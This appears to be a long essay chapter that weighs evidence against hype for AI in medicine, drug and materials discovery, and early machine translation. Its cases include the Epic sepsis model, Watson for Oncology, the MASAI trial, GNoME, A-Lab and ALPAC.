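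Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The same year, Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou published a method that was clearly more accurate than Google's. It combined Google searches with the CDC's past figures and adjusted itself every week. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues had already written in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, that the tool's problems were not inherent to big data.

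### Models for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, tests were scarce and hospitals needed to know quickly who had COVID-19 and who would become seriously ill. Hundreds of teams offered models to predict both. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they updated for two years. Their April 2020 update covered 66 models, some with a C index (equivalent to AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.99. They rated all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

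In the final version of their review, from July 2022, Wynants and colleagues assessed 606 models, or tests of models, that predicted who would catch covid-19 or how it would progress. They rated 545 at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. The typical model was built from 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome it predicted. Among the careful studies, the C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers built a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on other patients. The two ranges cover different models, so they don't measure the drop for any one model, but they strongly suggest that scores fell.

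COVID-19 models that used chest scans did no better. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, started from 2,212 studies and kept the 61 that were relevant and adequately documented. They judged none of the 61 potentially useful in a clinic. In 47, the researchers had tested the model only on data from the same source as its training data. Another 13 reported external validation, but in one of those the "external" data contained the training data. Several teams had compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who didn't, so a model could score well by detecting children's smaller chests.

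The haste was understandable, and the main harm was wasted work, since most of these models seem never to have reached a hospital. The models and the data were both flawed. After the summer of 2020, ordinary Covid tests were widely available, which removed much of the need for diagnostic models. A few of the models that predicted risk held up, including QCovid, which was built from the records of millions of patients in England. In February 2021, England's health service used it to add about 1.7 million people to its list of those advised to stay at home for their own protection.

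### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic medical records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

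In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUC was 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. An alert can help patients whom doctors have failed to treat in time, but the model caught only 183 such patients, who made up 7% of all the sepsis cases.

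In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, a form of leakage, so the model partly predicted what doctors already suspected. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

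Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays in four American health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time outsiders roughly confirmed the company's figures.

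The alerts were still mostly false. When each site set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold was 14 at the Michigan hospital and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood-count result, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

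Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of the 31,951 stays, 14.5% of the alerts were right. These accuracy figures, like most published ones, use only the highest score from each stay (or, for patients with sepsis, from the eight hours before it began). Staff have to deal with alerts as they come, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Measured this way, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

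Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with the standard version of Epic's model, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because an early false alarm muted the alerts just when the patient was about to become ill. Tuning the model to local patients would probably improve it, but wouldn't fix the problem with muting, which comes from how hospitals use the model.

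A mediocre model can also help patients if it is deployed well. In 2019 the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland ran a randomised trial of the original version of Epic's sepsis model in its emergency department, which Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022. For about half of the 598 patients, the model's alert appeared in the medical record and also went to a pharmacist, who could speed up the antibiotics. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place in one hospital, but it measured what happened to patients, which the larger accuracy studies did not.

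By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. The hospitals are responsible for that failure, since a better model was available.

### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then promised that Watson would draw on more research than any doctor could read and help choose the best treatment for each cancer patient. A doctor using the product, Watson for Oncology, entered a patient's details and received a list of treatments marked as recommended, worth considering or not recommended.

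The main published tests measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, India, it agreed with local specialists on 93% of 638 breast-cancer cases. In a South Korean study of 656 patients with colon cancer, the doctors' chosen treatment was among those Watson recommended only about 49% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the advice was good. A program that always agrees with doctors adds nothing, and when it disagrees, only the patients' later health can show who was right, but nobody ran a trial to find out whether patients lived longer.

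In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology, the company's system for suggesting cancer treatments. IBM's engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained the system largely on invented patients, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The recommendations therefore reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one rich American hospital, which may be one reason doctors in South Korea often chose different treatments. STAT found no evidence that the faulty advice had harmed a patient.

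The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on an advice tool built with IBM's Watson and shelved it without ever using it in routine care. University of Texas auditors criticised how the hospital handled the contracts but expressly gave no opinion on the science, so the project is weaker evidence against the technology than people often assume.

IBM eventually withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health-data business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. The model had flaws, but the larger failure was that IBM promised a product before anyone knew how to build it. IBM had advertised a machine that learned from the medical literature, but customers got one hospital's opinions in searchable form. Today's language models read medical papers and doctors' notes far better than Watson could, so a successor may yet do what IBM described.

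### Radiologists after 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction from the advice, and one has held up better than the other.

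The advice was bad. The number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) mentions a study by the American College of Radiology that projects steady growth until 2055.

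Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if a program missed a tumour. Cheaper and faster imaging, partly thanks to AI, has also increased demand, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that an AI tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, but so many scans are waiting that the saved time goes into more work.

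Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had been only about analysing images, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI. On that narrower reading, he was too early about radiology in general but close to right about some tasks, such as breast screening. His mistake was to generalise from one task to a whole profession. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such forecasts. Specialist training takes five or six years, so people who were put off radiology in 2016 could by now have been filling some of the vacancies.

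Radiology is weaker evidence that AI won't replace workers than people now often claim. Christoph Herpfer, the economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, makes that argument only on the condition that AI doesn't become able to do every part of the job. We can infer little about what will happen if it does from ten years in which AI read some scans well but couldn't do the rest of the work.

### Breast screening

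The best evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from the Swedish trial MASAI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, in Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

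*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover the following two years. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whose last mammogram looked normal, tend to be aggressive. The AI group had 82 of them, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

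AusDoc's headline slightly overstates the trial's result. A difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, and the true effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and it passed that test. This is a good result because the AI procedure needs far fewer radiologists, but it doesn't prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

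The value of the extra detections is also unclear. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a gain of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The next routine mammogram would presumably have caught many of the other extra cancers. Some might never have caused harm, and those women would have had treatment they did not need. It is reassuring that the gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, which can spread, but the trial was not designed to measure deaths. Even with a specificity of 98.5%, screening also gave about 15 healthy women per 1,000 a false alarm, so only about 30% of the women called back had cancer.

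German results were similar. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among 463,094 women in the country's screening programme, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose whether to use the program, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, but it comes from ordinary clinics.

MASAI avoided almost everything that went wrong in the earlier cases. Its task was narrow, its baseline was Sweden's existing screening procedure, and its researchers tested the program together with the radiologists who would act on its scores. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. England's health service launched a larger trial on November 23, 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three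 years. Recruitment has begun, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

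## Drugs and materials: fast prediction, slow experiments

The program in the Swedish trial read mammograms that clinics were already taking, and a radiologist could check its suggestions within minutes. Drug and materials researchers usually want predictions that are harder to check, such as which molecule might treat a disease or which crystal could exist. Someone then has to make the substance and test it, which can take a day for a crystal made in a furnace or ten years for a drug tested in hospitals. The slowest stage, or bottleneck, limits what speeding up the other stages can achieve.

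### What one fast stage can save

Computer engineers calculate that limit with a formula known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described the problem in 1967 for computers with several processors. Suppose a process takes 1 unit of time, and a share p of it goes on a stage that becomes s times as fast. That stage now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

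overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

A drug might need 12 years to reach patients, with 5 spent finding a promising molecule and 7 on trials and approval. If AI cut the 5 years to 18 months, the total would fall to eight and a half years, making the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. The company could truthfully announce that AI had made its early research more than three times as fast, but patients would still wait most of the original time. Even if the early stage took no time, the 7 years of trials and approval would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.7 times.

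The real limit may be lower. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10 to 15 years for the whole process and a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part alone. If AI cannot shorten 8.3 of the 12 years, it can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1.45. On the other hand, doubling the speed of the seven-year stage would save 3.5 years, and saving as much time in the five-year stage would require more than tripling its speed.

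The formula includes time but not failure, which matters at least as much for drugs. Only about 7.9% of drugs that enter trials win approval, so a company needs around 13 candidates for each success. A tool that picked better candidates could therefore be worth more than one that picked them sooner, and trial results are the place to look for that effect.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

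A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate it, Phase 2 gives the first indication of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 tries to confirm the benefit in a larger group. In a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, "How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?", Madura Jayatunga and colleagues went through the projects of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results succeeded (about 87%), as did 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results. The historical rates are 40% to 65% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

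*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual interpretation of these figures. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, such as whether it stays in the blood long enough and does no serious harm, and chemists have plenty of past data on these questions to train models on. Phase 2 tests an idea about the disease, such as whether blocking a particular protein makes patients better. On this interpretation, AI has improved the molecules but hasn't yet reduced the risk that the idea is wrong.

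The sample is too small to support the second part of that reading. With 4 successes among 10 drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%, which is consistent with either no improvement or a very large one. The Phase 1 result is more precise, with a plausible range of about 69% to 96%.

The high Phase 1 success rate may also have causes other than good design. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these drugs rely on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. BCG also defined "AI-discovered" broadly, including vaccines, drugs aimed at proteins that AI had identified, and existing drugs that a company wanted to try on a new disease. An existing drug often has a safety record, so it should pass Phase 1 easily however it was chosen.

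*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a newer count. The health-data company IQVIA verified that AI had played a part in each project, then compared small drug companies' AI projects with those of similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI projects succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for the others, and they did about as well as the others in Phase 2. Roland reasonably argues that if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would have failed in Phase 2. But the group is small, and too few of its drugs have reached Phase 3 to compare. Across the industry, success rates didn't change in 2025, and development took as long as at any time in the past decade, partly because companies were slow to recruit patients.

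A higher Phase 1 success rate produces more medicines. If 100 drugs enter trials and 50% pass Phase 1, 50 drugs go on to Phase 2. If 40% of those pass Phase 2 and 60% of the remainder pass Phase 3, 12 become medicines. With a Phase 1 success rate of 87.5% and the same later rates, 21 would. According to Santoro (2026), BCG estimates that a drug's chance of reaching the market rises from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming later success rates don't change.

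But the 21 medicines need about 87 Phase 2 trials, compared with 50 for the 12, so in both cases the company pays for roughly four Phase 2 trials per approved drug. Santoro puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase 1 trial, $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million or far more for Phase 3. AI has therefore so far saved money mainly in Phase 1, where a failed trial costs the least.

### Three drugs, three meanings of "AI-discovered"

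Recursion, an American company, took REC-994 into trials for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Its chief executive at the time, Chris Gibson, called the disease the first area the company had explored with AI. *Bringing CCM into a dish* describes the original search. Gibson and colleagues silenced a gene linked to the disease in human blood-vessel cells, looked for compounds that restored the cells' normal structure, and tested the best ones in mice. One of these, tempol, which chemists had known for decades, became REC-994. The computer-aided search linked this compound to a disease whose genetic cause was already known.

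Recursion tested REC-994 in 62 patients. After a year, the lesions had shrunk in 50% of those on the higher dose and 28% of those on a placebo, according to the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025). With about 20 patients in each of three groups, that is a difference of four or five people. Recursion had called the trial "signal-finding" and said it was too small to show statistical significance. When patients stayed on the drug longer, the trend disappeared. Patients who switched from the placebo to the higher dose didn't improve either. Recursion stopped developing the drug in May 2025.

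Recursion's shares fell 13% that day (Philpott, 2025, *Recursion axes drug programmes to streamline pipeline*). The company dropped or paused four other projects at the same time, and none of the six it kept was in a late-stage trial. A single Phase 2 failure is weak evidence against AI, though, because most drugs fail at that stage. The Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, a patient group, has since taken over the drug and wants to find out whether some patients really responded (*REC-994 Assets Transferred*).

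Rentosertib has a much better claim to the label. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. One program from Insilico Medicine (2026) used data from scarred tissue, published research and patents to rank possible targets, and a protein called TNIK came first. Another program generated the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to candidate took roughly 18 months.

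In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients in China took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was how much air they could force out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), this volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose in one pill and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. The plausible ranges are wide, at 11 to 186 for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the true difference between slightly below zero and about 250 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the drug works.

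Serious side effects occurred in 7 of the 18 patients on the highest single dose, compared with 3 of the 17 on placebo, and liver damage was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Insilico Medicine says that side effect rates were similar across the groups, which is roughly true when all side effects are counted.

In July 2026 Insilico Medicine announced the start of a Phase 3 trial of an AI-developed drug, which will follow 320 people for 52 weeks. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that finding a candidate takes it 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico picked the drug's target, TNIK, at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. That would be almost 11 years, towards the short end of the usual range for drug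 development. Even if the search for the molecule had taken no time, more than nine of those years would remain.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has by far the strongest trial results of the three. In a trial of 606 adults, the drug company Takeda compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved pill from Bristol Myers Squibb that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of the patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The American regulator, the FDA, is due to decide on approval in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

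It is also the hardest to call a product of AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which began the project, chose TYK2 in 2011, when genetic studies had already tied it to immune diseases, according to Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*. Its partner, the software firm Schrödinger, assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer and estimates that the same work in a laboratory would have taken over five years. The main method was a simulation that calculates from physics how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. That isn't machine learning, since nobody trained it on labelled examples of good drugs.

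A crucial idea came from a competitor. According to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, the team already had a candidate when scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that a different part of the protein was a more selective target. The team switched to that site and chose one of several promising structures, partly because it resembled one Bristol Myers Squibb had published. Two years later, the team had the new drug. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's programme head, Graham Heap, describes Schrödinger's contribution as "AI assisted design", which is fair only if AI means any advanced use of computers.

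Another new TYK2 drug, envudeucitinib, has had comparable Phase 3 results, with 40% of patients having completely clear skin after 24 weeks, according to Dermatology Times. Both drugs aim to block TYK2 almost completely all day, so some of zasocitinib's success probably comes from that strategy rather than from the way its designers found the molecule. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, many people will presumably call it the first AI-designed medicine. Approval would be a great success for computational chemistry, but it would be little evidence of whether AI can choose the right biological target. The rentosertib trial tests that more directly.

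### Two million crystals

Materials scientists have had the same argument about crystals, which are solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, solar panels and computer chips all depend on particular crystals. In November 2023 Amil Merchant, Ekin Dogus Cubuk and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published "Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery". They had trained a neural network called GNoME to estimate whether a proposed crystal would be stable, meaning that it would not release energy by breaking up into other compounds. The team checked the most promising candidates with a standard physics calculation, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

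DeepMind's paper "Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" reported 2.2 million new structures that were stable relative to previously known crystals. About 381,000 of them remained stable when the comparison also included the other new structures. Earlier work had identified roughly 48,000 stable crystals. DeepMind's announcement described the find as equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

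Predicting the result of the physics calculation is a narrow task, and GNoME became very good at it. By the last rounds, the calculation found more than 80% of the structures it selected to be stable. Calling these structures discovered materials claims more than the calculation can support, because it is an approximation that treats the crystal as if it were at absolute zero. It also doesn't show how to make the substance or whether it would be useful.

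In "Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?" (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 381,000 predicted compounds and found scant evidence of any that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds. Thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to use in a product. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "material", which they would keep for substances with some demonstrated use. They did not dismiss the method, and expected the list to contain some genuinely new compounds.

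DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. The paper counts 736. Those laboratories worked without GNoME, so the matches are good evidence that its predictions are often right about stability, but not that it helped anyone find a material. Dividing 736 by the 381,000 predictions wouldn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the predicted crystals.

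### The robot laboratory

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, *Nature* also published a paper by Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Software proposed recipes based on published ones. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine measured how each product scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Models then analyzed the pattern, and if the recipe had failed, the system tried another. The paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

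Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues examined each of the products in "Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis" (Leeman and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The most common problem was disorder. A predicted crystal might have two metals alternating in fixed positions, like the colours on a chessboard. In a real furnace, the metals often end up scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists may have known that mixed version for years. The two versions have nearly identical X-ray patterns, except that the ordered crystal has some extra, fainter peaks. Leeman and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this mixed kind. They also found that the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns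 was not yet reliable.

Ceder replied publicly that a person could have analysed the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which worked through dozens of recipes with little human help. That would have been an achievement even if every compound had already been known, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the paper's title. The team had automated the making of the powders, but the process was weak at identifying what had been made.

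The same problem arose in 2025, when Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft presented MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties. They had one made as a demonstration, and its measured stiffness was within 20% of their target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it was a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972, and that it was in the model's training data. The stiffness prediction may still be good, but a known compound can't show that the model finds new ones.

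AI has had clearer success in materials science where it replaces a slow calculation rather than an experiment. Simulating how atoms move requires the forces between them, which physicists can compute accurately but slowly. Researchers now train models on a limited number of these calculations and use the models to predict the rest. Oliver Unke and colleagues wrote in "Machine Learning Force Fields" (2021) that work that once needed a supercomputer could now run on a laptop. In 2021 DeepMind published a neural network meant to improve the basic calculation itself, but when Heng Zhao and colleagues tried it on compounds of metals such as iron, it failed to produce an answer for about 30% of them.

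At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to test all 381,000 crystals. Researchers don't need to test them all, but they do have to choose which ones to try, and stability alone is a poor guide to usefulness. The withdrawn MIT paper about a thousand materials scientists had seemed to supply the missing evidence that AI's suggestions lead to products. As of late 2026, no study of similar scale has replaced it.

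### What scientists say is holding them up

Researchers in many fields now describe the same pattern. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with records of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and a list of more than 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would therefore do the same work in 38, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

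*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

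Most of the study's researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI, and the scientists came from online panels, where heavy AI users may be overrepresented. Both biases would more likely inflate the reported time savings than the complaints about backlogs. The answers are also impressions, and people often misjudge how long their work takes. Still, Google had no obvious reason to invent a bottleneck, and the study's findings fit the drug trials well.

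A longer backlog isn't bad in itself, but a laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year gains much more if AI helps it pick a better ten. The language models that Bao and colleagues tested had a weakness here, because they rated almost every idea above average. Fields also differ in how easily they can check an answer. Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which follows formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a laboratory and a living system. This difference probably explains much of why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in biology.

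### Could AI speed up the experiments too?

The limit from Amdahl's formula holds only if the other stages stay the same speed, and there are good reasons to think they will get faster. DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, with robots meant to make and examine hundreds of materials a day. At 200 a day, the 300 years would fall to about five. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds automated research systems, told Hall that today's robots can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories are also expensive. But these are problems of engineering and money, so they are more likely to be overcome with time than a limit set by a law of nature.

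In medicine, the hope rests on better drugs as much as on faster trials. Amodei argues that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and statistically he is right. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The difference between zasocitinib and its rival was so large that around 55 patients in each group would normally have been enough to detect it. Takeda enrolled about 300 in each group, and nearly 3,000 patients across its Phase 3 trials. One reason companies run trials that large is to find side effects too rare to appear among a hundred people, and a stronger drug doesn't reduce that need. A trial that measures lung function over a year also has to last at least a year.

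Some of the delay is deliberate. In *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025), David Siderovski, a pharmacologist at the University of North Texas, says that companies using AI usually tackle only one small part of a process that is slow to keep patients safe. Regulators could shorten some steps, for instance by accepting a blood test that predicts how a patient will do years later. AI might help find such tests, but regulators would still need long trials to learn whether to trust them.

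The larger gain would come from fewer failures. Santoro, who is otherwise sceptical of the boom, thinks AI would be most valuable for working out which proteins drive a disease and which patients will respond. If AI raised the Phase 2 success rate from 40% to 60%, the same number of Phase 2 trials would lead to 50% more medicines, and each would cost less in failed trials. He considers it an open question whether biology can be predicted that well. AI has passed many other limits since 2024, which is a reason to doubt sceptics who say it can't, but no drug has yet settled the matter. Phase 2 results for about 50 AI-discovered drugs would be enough to tell a 60% success rate from a 40% one, and BCG had results for ten.

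## How disappointment became funding cuts

Nobody yet knows whether AI picks better drugs, but investors are still funding efforts to find out. Earlier AI researchers depended on a few government agencies. Between the mid-1960s and the early 1990s, funders gave up on four large parts of the field. Gartner's description of AI as a technology that repeatedly rises and collapses reflects this history. The usual explanation, that researchers promised too much and their sponsors lost patience, fits machine translation fairly well and the other three cases less well.

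### Machine translation

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. A typist who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every few seconds. IBM called the result "an unqualified success" in its press release, *701 Translator* (1954).

The machine's dictionary held 250 Russian words, and the linguists had written six rules for choosing and ordering them. For example, "major general" in Russian is *gyeneral mayor*, so the linguists gave *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the computer came to a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, estimated that scientific writing in general might take up to a hundred such rules. He admitted that nobody could yet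 put in a Russian book and get out an English one, but he thought machines might be translating in important fields within five years, "perhaps three".

American military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they and the National Science Foundation funded machine translation research for about a decade. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them. ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none would do so soon.

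The committee cited a test in which people read Russian physics papers in different translations. Readers of the raw machine version were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a person corrected the machine's output first, the comprehension gap shrank to 13%. But at Georgetown, the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human translations and cost more. Some of the raw output left the reader to choose between meanings. One list of plants included "onion/bow" because Russian has a single word for both.

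ALPAC also asked whether anyone needed machine translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 more had registered for work with the employment service in Washington. Machines therefore had to beat cheap, plentiful labour, and somewhat better output would not have been enough.

The committee estimated that machine translation had cost about $20 million so far. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks American research in the field received nearer $12–13 million, because the committee's total included conferences, computer equipment and loosely related linguistics. He says the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. By the year after the report, only a small number of American institutions still had projects, according to Nelson (1967).

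The cut was more gradual than it sounds. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee also did not want to end research on computers and language. Because some readers feared that the report would have that effect, Pierce recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, which develops computer methods for studying language. That was more per year than the agencies had been spending on machine translation, even by the committee's high figure.

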